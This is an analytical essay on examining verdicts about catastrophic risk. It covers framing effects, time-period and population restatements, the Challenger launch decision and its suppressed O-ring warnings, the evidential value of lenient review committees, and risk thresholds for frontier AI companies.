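An examiner can use these findings to test a verdict. Grüne-Yanoff describes presenting a choice in several formats at once, to see how robust people's preferences are and help them reflect. For a verdict on catastrophic risk, the test has four steps:

1. Write down the verdict and the description that its authors used.
2. Restate the choice, changing one feature at a time and keeping the evidence fixed.
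3. Record which restatements reverse the verdict. If possible, give them to separate groups, since people who see two versions together may try to make their answers agree.
4. For each reversal, identify what the new description added. If it added nothing, the authors need a verdict that they can defend under both descriptions. If it added a fact, ask whether that fact matters morally.

| Feature | Original | Restatement | What the restatement may add |
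|---|---|---|---|
| Units | A 0.0001% chance of killing everyone | 1 in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths | Nothing for 1 in a million. The expected deaths omit the fact that everyone would die together |
| Time span | 1% a year | About 63% a century | A longer period of exposure, unless the activity was always going to last a century |
| Population | One resident's chance of death | Deaths in the whole country | The number of people exposed |
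| Options | Go ahead or abandon the project | Go ahead, wait for another test, or abandon it | A possibly better option |
| Reference point | Lives saved | Deaths that remain | Nothing, if both descriptions are complete |

A reversal often exposes two conflicting principles. In the disease problem, a person may believe both that it is wrong to risk saving nobody and that it is wrong to condemn 400 people to certain death. Natalie Gold and Christian List, whose account Grüne-Yanoff summarises, suggest that each description brings to mind only one of these beliefs. The examiner can compare the two and ask which should take priority.

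The units used to state risks can mislead people even when they can see the numbers. Müller and Blunk (2024), in *Adapt/Exchange decisions or generic choices*, asked 66 people to choose between two options, each with a risk of 0.2 to 0.8 per cent of one harm and 2 to 8 per cent of another. Some learned that the smaller percentages referred to damage to an industrial plant and the larger ones to a spoiled product, a much less serious harm. In that group, 77 per cent reported ignoring the decimal point, so that 0.6 per cent counted like 6 per cent. This may have been a crude way to give the worse harm ten times the weight. But a third of those who knew only about "factor A" and "factor B" did the same, although they didn't know which harm was worse. Writing both risks as cases per 1,000 would remove the decimal point.

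The experiment also showed that the industrial story by itself hardly changed how often people chose each option, whereas learning that one harm was much worse changed it a great deal. This is encouraging because severity is a good reason to change a choice.

The probability people give can depend on how the question is worded. They give a lower probability to death "from an accident" than to death from a list of causes that names car crashes, plane crashes, fires and drowning. An expert who estimates the chance of "a catastrophe" may likewise give a lower figure than one who considers each route to it separately. The examiner should ask for both estimates. If the routes cover every possibility and no two can occur together, their probabilities must add up to the total, and any gap needs explaining.

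Restating the options can mean combining decisions as well as adding alternatives. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices together. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73 per cent) chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the certain loss together win $250 or lose $750 with the same probabilities, so that combination is better in every case. When another 86 people saw the two combinations written out, all chose the better one. As with the pair of coin bets used against Buchak's rule, judging the choices separately led to a worse result.

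Tversky and Kahneman suggest translating every version of a problem into one standard form. A table of all the outcomes and probabilities comes close to a neutral description that everyone could use, but someone still has to choose which outcomes to list, and Grüne-Yanoff doubts that a truly neutral frame exists.

### A year or a century

As the figures for nuclear war showed, a constant risk of 1 per cent a year becomes about 63 per cent over a century if the years are independent, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The same risk is about 10 per cent over a decade and 1 in 36,000 a day. Stating the risk per century rather than per day makes it sound disastrous instead of almost harmless.

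For someone who maximises expected utility, the verdict should be the same whichever period they use, provided that the benefits cover that period too. Suppose that each safe year brings a benefit b, and that a catastrophe costs L and ends the activity. Each year that the activity reaches contributes 0.99b − 0.01L on average. The chance of reaching the second year is 0.99, the third 0.99², and so on, so the total for the century is

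(0.99b − 0.01L) × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹).

The second bracket is always positive, so a century of the risk is worth accepting exactly when a single year of it is. A person who accepts a 1 per cent risk each year but refuses a 63 per cent risk over a century may have compared a century of risk with one year of benefits, or may be using a fixed limit on probability, such as a de minimis threshold.

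A reversal can have better reasons. If the project is a one-year trial, the 63 per cent figure applies to something nobody has proposed. If a government has no plans to give up its nuclear weapons, the annual figure leaves out most of the danger, as the ten-year assurance in the 1957 report did. The longer period also includes later generations, which many would consider morally important. The risk may also change over time, as Nye argued about deterrence.

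### One person's chance and a country's deaths

Suppose a country of 50 million people is considering a new source of energy. It would save each resident $100 a year and give each a 1 in 1 million annual chance of dying in an accident. If a life is worth $7 million, the risk costs each person $7 a year, leaving a net gain of $93. A critic points out that the plan will kill about 50 people a year.

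The two descriptions may provoke opposite reactions, but the calculation gives the same result for both. Fifty deaths valued at $7 million each come to $350 million, against total savings of $5 billion. Anyone who accepts the plan on the first description and rejects it on the second has to explain what changed. They might answer that they doubt whether money can compensate for deaths, but that doubt applies to the individual calculation too.

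So far, the accidents in the example have been separate, but each person could face the same risk from a single accident that would kill everyone.

| | Separate accidents | One accident that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Each resident's annual chance of death | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that nobody dies this year | Practically zero | 99.9999% |
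| Chance that nobody survives this year | Practically zero | 1 in 1 million |

As in the comparison with lightning, these cases differ only in the last two rows. A person who accepts separate accidents but refuses the chance of losing the whole country is therefore responding to a real difference. Whether that difference justifies the refusal depends on how much worse they think it is for a whole society to die than for the same number of people to die separately.

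Large totals do not always make people more cautious. Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll, whom Grüne-Yanoff cites, argue that people feel less compassion for large groups of victims than for individuals. They propose describing a mass tragedy as many individual ones. An examiner can use such a description to check whether a committee understands what eight billion deaths would mean. The examiner should also give the total, since a story about one victim leaves out the scale.

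### Does bad news make risk a dealbreaker?

News coverage mostly uses emphasis framing. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) tests its effect on opinions about robots that work alongside factory staff. In the study, 1,151 people in Germany each read one of six invented newspaper articles, which presented the robots' effect on safety, jobs or workers' autonomy as either good or bad. They then rated the robots' risks, benefits and overall value. The average value rating was 60.0 per cent after a positive article and 56.8 per cent after a negative one.

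Brauner and colleagues conclude that negative framing often makes risk a "dealbreaker", which large benefits cannot offset. After positive articles, by contrast, people simply added up risks and benefits. This is an important claim, because it would mean that the tone of an article changes how people make trade-offs as well as how dangerous they think something is. However, the published figures point the other way. For the negative articles, the fitted equation in the appendix is

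value = −0.091 + 0.687s + 0.630b − 0.324sb,

where b is the perceived benefit. The paper labels s as perceived risk and gives its coefficient a minus sign in the main text. But only the plus sign fits the data. With the average scores of 0.558 for s and 0.628 for b, the equation gives a value of 0.57, close to the reported average, while a minus sign gives a value below zero. A higher s therefore means that people thought the robots were safer. An extra unit of benefit adds 0.630 − 0.324s, so benefits mattered *more* to people who thought the robots were dangerous, which is the opposite of a dealbreaker.

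The articles also made different factual claims. One reported that robots could reduce severe injuries by 30 per cent, and its counterpart reported that they could increase them by 30 per cent. Readers who believed one article had different evidence from readers who believed the other, so the two groups could reasonably reach different opinions.

Even without these problems, the study would be only loosely relevant to catastrophe. Participants rated a technology after reading a few sentences, and nobody had to decide whether to accept a risk. A factory can also compensate an injured worker and change its robots, but nobody can recover from extinction, so treating extinction as a dealbreaker may be a considered principle, like maximin, rather than a reaction to alarming news. The examiner can check by presenting the same evidence in a favourable tone, since a person who holds the principle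 will still refuse the risk.

### "Danger" and "risk" in statements about AI

In his September 2026 call to pace AI development, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that misaligned systems could cause "catastrophic damage". Six days later, Anthropic announced that it was bringing in outside evaluators to test its models and safeguards. In *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, Parra-Orlandoni (2026) sees two vocabularies here, one treating AI as a danger to civilisation and the other as a risk to manage. Organisations outside the AI companies also move from the first to the second. Britain's AI Security Institute writes of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" and then tracks it with benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calls the industry's preparations for existential threats "entirely inadequate" and then grades companies on 37 indicators.

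Parra-Orlandoni argues that talk of danger and talk of risk make different responses seem appropriate. Danger suggests moral limits, blame and emergency powers, while risk suggests probabilities, audits and regular reports. People who use one vocabulary may therefore fail to persuade people who use the other. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned central bankers that financial innovation had made a "catastrophic meltdown" more likely. His argument was about probabilities, but Parra-Orlandoni thinks his audience heard only the alarming phrase and largely dismissed him.

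The essay relies on a few chosen statements and does not measure how audiences responded to them. There is no contradiction in calling something dangerous and then measuring it, as doctors do with infections. The change of vocabulary matters if it also changes the verdict. To test this, the examiner can rewrite both statements in the same form, giving the event, its probability, the period, the people exposed and the proposed response. If a company's "catastrophic danger" turns out to mean a 5 per cent chance of mass death within ten years, the examiner can ask whether outside testing is an adequate response to that risk, and what test result would make the company stop.

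The word "danger" conveys some things that a probability cannot, such as that particular people would be to blame or that nobody could compensate the victims. These may be good reasons to refuse an otherwise acceptable risk. An institution that relies on them should state them as premises, so that they count equally in a technical report and a public warning.

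## Tracing how the institution reached its verdict

The analyst who first assesses a danger seldom makes the final decision. Other people summarise the finding before it reaches the decision-makers, and any summary can drop a qualification that the analyst thought essential. To find such omissions, an examiner collects every version of the finding and notes its date, author, readers and exact wording. Where a qualification disappears between two versions, the examiner asks whether new evidence justified removing it, who could have objected, and who could have overruled an objection.

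Johnson traces CERN's 2008 assurance about black holes through three versions. Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which allows for a small, insignificant risk. CERN's safety group relied on their paper but wrote of "no conceivable danger". The laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee then called the group's report "proof" of safety. The claim became stronger each time, although the underlying analysis stayed the same. CERN's chief science officer had told *The New Yorker* a year earlier that officials had instructions to call the probability zero rather than very small.

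### The warnings about *Challenger*'s seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its two booster rockets had failed in the cold. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published that June, reproduces enough memos, charts and testimony to show, almost hour by hour, how NASA and Thiokol came to accept the risk of launching.

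Each joint had two O-rings, the second as a backup. Tests showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, so the backup might not seal. The table lists what people wrote or said about the seals from then on, using documents and testimony that the Rogers Commission collected.

| Date | Source and audience | Content |
|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | Marshall's list of critical parts | If the first seal leaks, the second may not hold, and the shuttle and crew could be lost |
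| 8 February 1985 | Thiokol to Marshall | Cold "enhanced probability" of gas passing the first seal. The condition is "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 21 February 1985 | NASA's top-level readiness review | The damage is "acceptable", partly because of "redundancy". No reference to cold |
| 19 August 1985 | Thiokol and Marshall to NASA headquarters | The lack of a good second seal is "most critical", but flying is safe if the joints pass certain checks |
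| 15 January 1986 | Top-level readiness review for *Challenger* | Nothing about the seals |
| 27 January, about 9 pm | Thiokol to Marshall | Do not launch with the seals below 53°F (12°C) |
| 27 January, 11 pm | Thiokol to Marshall | Launch. Cold is a concern, but the data are inconclusive |
| 28 January, 5 am | Marshall's project managers to its director | Thiokol had a concern about the cold, now resolved |
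| 28 January, 9 am | Mission management team | Ice on the launch pad, but apparently nothing about the seals |

In February 1985, Thiokol linked seal damage to temperature for the first time, after a launch at 53°F in which hot gas got past the first seal and blackened the grease behind it. Within two weeks, the warning about cold had been dropped. The top-level reviewers had no reason to ask about the weather, because they received no such warning and read that the seals had redundancy, more than two years after Marshall had stopped classifying the joint as redundant.

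Later evidence made the omission worse. In June 1985 Thiokol reported how well the rings sprang back after being squeezed. At 100°F (38°C) a ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, that a failure could bring "a catastrophe of the highest order". The conclusions and recommendations of the August briefing did not include the results Thiokol had reported in June.

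That summer Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle because of damage to the seals in another type of joint. He then waived it for every flight, including the six before *Challenger*'s. The officials in charge of the shuttle programme did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the seal problems in its tracking system, although nobody had solved them. When the Commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

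### The night before the launch

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). In a teleconference that evening, Lund presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under it the shuttle might have to wait until April.

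Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

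He also described a reversal of the burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe. Lund gave the same explanation for changing his mind. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held on *Challenger*'s flight. An engineer who gave the seals a 1 in 10 chance of failing couldn't have met that standard either, though hardly anyone would launch seven people at those odds to avoid a delay.

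The engineers' evidence did have gaps. Boisjoly could not put a number on the danger, and gas had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F. But the managers compared only the flights with damage, and among those the temperatures showed no pattern. With the undamaged flights included, the Rogers Commission found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

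(7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033,

or about 1 in 300. Temperature was not the only difference, because all four cold flights took place after Thiokol had adopted a higher-pressure leak test that probably made damage more common. Counting only the 15 flights since that change, six of which had damage, the chance is still only about 1 in 91. The data already available that night supported the engineers better than their charts did.

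Boisjoly and Thompson could object but not overrule anyone. Thiokol's managers had something close to a veto because Hardy would not go against them, so the launch depended on them changing their minds. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, decided not to alert the next level up, although his deputy had recommended it. When he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle programme, around 11.30 that night, they discussed the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the argument about the seals. Aldrich, two other senior officials and the launch director testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

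At the end of the teleconference, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Their silence was poor evidence of agreement, because the engineers had already lost the argument inside their own company. Robert Ebeling, who had called the first meeting about the cold that afternoon, did not confront the managers, and the Online Ethics Center records that ten years later he felt he should have done more. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued for a delay after the call, but officials told him it was not his concern. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

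### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Engineers and managers also disagreed about the overall danger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

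The managers' figure was hard to reconcile with experience. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000. For the shuttle's main engines alone, Marshall's engineers estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management 1 in 100,000.

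The shuttle's clean record gave little support to the managers' estimate of the risk. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79 per cent, so the record fitted their estimate almost as well.

NASA officials replied that statistics from uncrewed rockets did not apply, because the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability *was* close to 1 or that it *ought* to be. Price describes 1 in 100,000 as the risk management said it was aiming for, which would make it a target rather than an estimate. When a reassuring figure has no calculation behind it, an examiner should check whether a target has been mistaken for an estimate. Later writers made a similar mistake in the story about Compton, presenting a limit on acceptable risk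 as the result of a calculation.

### Gradual drift, pressure or misconduct

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of the decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She attributed it to what she called the normalisation of deviance. On her account, the people involved accepted a small departure from what the design predicted, and when the shuttle came back safely, they came to consider that departure normal. The next one then looked small too, so they did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

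The history of the seals fits her account well. The designers had expected no erosion. When it appeared, Thiokol calculated that it could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Officials accepted this margin of about 5 per cent. In April 1985 a ring in another type of joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the predicted maximum, and the flights continued. The engineers had also accepted some erosion. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying within the range of conditions on earlier flights.

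Feynman describes how safe returns came to count as evidence of safety. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion on one flight had reached only a third of the ring's radius, while a test ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compares this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. He argues that the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

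The Rogers Commission put more weight on pressure. It concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". The witnesses disagreed about how direct the pressure was. McDonald told the Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess the data. Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol itself had asked for the break. Mason said Hardy's remark had made little difference to him, but Lund said it had made him wonder what he had missed.

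Some of the evidence suggests misconduct. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and had failed to tell senior officials. These are different charges, because a manager who should have known but didn't may have concealed nothing. Mulloy maintained that the matter belonged at his level because the launch broke no existing rule. Aldrich replied that NASA's requirements obliged managers to pass critical problems up to him. Managers clearly failed to report the problem, but it is unclear whether they intended to deceive anyone.

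Drift best explains why the seals were missing from the readiness review on 15 January, before anyone knew how cold it would be. It explains less convincingly what happened twelve days later. The engineers were trying to stop the drift by proposing a limit of 53°F, and their managers gave up that limit within half an hour. Pressure from NASA and the reversed burden of proof explain this better. The two explanations also call for different remedies. Replacing a few managers may stop misconduct but not drift, and protecting dissenters helps only if somebody can still see something to object to.

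### When the origin counts against the verdict

It is tempting to conclude that a verdict reached in this way must be wrong, but that would be the genetic fallacy of rejecting a claim merely because of its origin. A better test is to ask whether the process would have produced the same verdict if the risk had been unacceptable. Suppose a committee approves 99 per cent of the projects whose risks are acceptable and 90 per cent of those whose risks are not. Someone who starts with a 50 per cent belief that a project's risk is acceptable and then learns that the committee approved it should now have a belief of

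(0.5 × 0.99)/(0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.52,

or 52 per cent. The approval is almost worthless as evidence. The table varies how often the committee approves unacceptable risks, keeping the other figures the same.

| Unacceptable risks that the committee approves | Belief that the risk is acceptable after approval | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52% | 9% |
| 50% | 66% | 2% |
| 10% | 91% | 1% |

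Approval from a very lenient committee should barely change anyone's confidence that a project is safe. It doesn't count against the project, but the case for safety needs other support. A refusal from the same committee is strong evidence of danger because the committee rarely refuses anything. Thiokol had certified the boosters for every earlier flight and wanted to keep NASA's business, so its initial recommendation not to launch Challenger deserved far more weight than its later recommendation to launch.

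Repeating a weak review doesn't help much. Four independent committees of the most lenient kind would raise the belief only from 50 to 59 per cent. NASA's readiness reviews also had four levels, but these weren't independent because each relied on information passed to it by the level below.

John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the Large Hadron Collider's safety reviews, called them a "foregone conclusion" in an interview that Johnson quotes. If a review could have reached only one result, its approval adds no evidence of safety. But Ellis said this because every new worry came back to the same argument about cosmic rays, which other physicists can examine. An examiner can therefore disregard the approval and still assess the argument.

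A committee's history gives some idea of its error rates, though nobody can measure them precisely. The examiner can ask whether the committee has ever refused a project, on what grounds, and what happened to the people who recommended refusal. The examiner may also be able to give the committee a test case with a hidden flaw and see whether it notices.

### Assessors with no stake

A good reform should make a process less likely to approve an unacceptable risk without making it refuse everything. One proposal is to bring in assessors who gain nothing from approval. NASA already employed safety staff, but their independence was of no use because none of them took part in the teleconference or sat on the team that managed the countdown.

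In experimental science, there may be almost no independent experts. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there to do research. Johnson reports that all five members of the group that assessed the collider's safety belonged to CERN's theory division. Giddings worked elsewhere but was expecting a visiting position at the laboratory. Banning everyone with a connection to CERN could exclude most of the people able to follow the argument. It is more practical to disclose those connections, bring in people from neighbouring fields such as astrophysics, and publish the analysis so that critics can check it.

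Price suggests limiting who can overrule the experts, just as hospital managers should not be able to overrule consultants on critical care. At Thiokol this rule would have stopped the launch. But it would also leave nobody able to correct an expert who was too cautious, and Boisjoly did not want it. He told the Commission that managers had the right to hear the engineers and then decide, but he objected to how they used that right. A milder rule would let managers overrule the engineers but require them to tell everyone higher up.

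### Review by a court

A judge has no career in particle physics to protect and can hear critics the laboratory would rather ignore. But American courts have not been consistent about catastrophic risks. In 1946 an appeals court considered coal mining that might make a railway line subside. It declared that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds", a position that resembles maximin. In 1997 a federal court in Hawaii used estimated probabilities and costs when it refused to stop NASA from launching the Cassini space probe, which carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium.

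Johnson recommends that a court examine the experts when it cannot assess the physics itself. A judge would look at the scientists' career interests, the norms of their community and who holds power in it. The judge would also consider how complex the safety argument is, because every discretionary step leaves room for bias, and could compare what experts say about their own experiment with what they say about other people's risks. Johnson's example is the physicist Lisa Randall, who called the risk of dangerous black holes at the collider "essentially nonexistent" but warned, when writing about finance, that experts have conflicts of interest and that their assessments leave out unlikely events. Randall acknowledged the tension and did not know how to resolve it.

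These questions are reasonable, but a court that relied on the answers alone would learn little about the danger. Nearly every large experiment has a complicated safety case written by people whose careers depend on the experiment, so Johnson's warning signs would appear whether or not it was safe. Preferring simple arguments could even count against careful work, since Giddings and Mangano's analysis was long partly because it covered what would happen if their first reassurance failed. A court's main advantage is that it can bring the whole record into the open and make the laboratory answer objections in public, though the verdict still depends on those answers.

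### Limits agreed in advance

NASA had postponed *Challenger*'s launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, so it was willing to stop for some dangers, but it had no launch rule for the temperature of the booster joints. The next morning an inspection crew measured about 8°F (−13°C) on part of the right booster and did not report it, because no rule covered surface temperatures. A limit set months earlier would have given the crew a reason to report the reading. It would also have removed the grounds for Mulloy's complaint about inventing a rule on the eve of a launch.

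But a limit does little good if the person it restrains can waive it. Mulloy both imposed and waived the launch constraint. An examiner should therefore ask who can waive a limit, who has to be told, and how often it has been waived.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, apply this idea to companies that develop the most advanced AI. They define a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. They argue that a company should set this limit before it estimates a risk, because afterwards it has strong incentives to find the risk acceptable. However, a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors each estimate one stage of a scenario. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much AI helps someone acquire a pathogen,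 and another how much it helps them release it.

Whoever sets the limit must first decide what it covers. A limit on the risk over one year fits a company's business cycle but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A limit on the risk that a new model *adds* requires a baseline, and it is unclear whether that baseline should include competitors' models. If it includes models that competitors are expected to release but have not yet released, each company could justify acting recklessly by predicting that its competitors will do the same.

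Setting the level then requires three value judgements, according to Koessler and colleagues:

- How should potential harms be weighed against benefits? Maritime regulators took a ratio of benefit to deaths from aviation, measuring the benefits by company revenue, but revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.
- How much should the cost of precautions count? Some regulators refuse risks above a certain level whatever the cost of reducing them, and consider cost only below it.
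- When the estimates are uncertain, is it worse to allow a dangerous system or to block a safe one?

Copying a limit from another industry doesn't avoid these judgements. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British standard for transporting dangerous substances sets the maximum probability at one in a million a year, while a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels sets it at one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The Dutch nuclear industry limits the probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people to 10⁻⁵/N² a year. That is one in 100,000 for ten deaths and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths, so the expected number of deaths allowed falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001 a year. Under this formula, one large accident counts as much worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths.

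In mid-2024 Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this kind. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, but they could choose what to measure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published thresholds based on what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI called its capability limits "risk thresholds", although they did not specify how likely or severe a harm could be. The European Union's AI Act placed extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That figure identifies models that need scrutiny, but it doesn't determine whether their risks are acceptable.

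Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They think regulators should eventually set the limits, because companies do not bear most of the harm. An examiner can check what harm any later policy covers, the highest probability of that harm it allows, over what period, and who can stop the project. If the policy only lists forbidden capabilities, the examiner should ask the company what probability of disaster it considered acceptable when it wrote the list.
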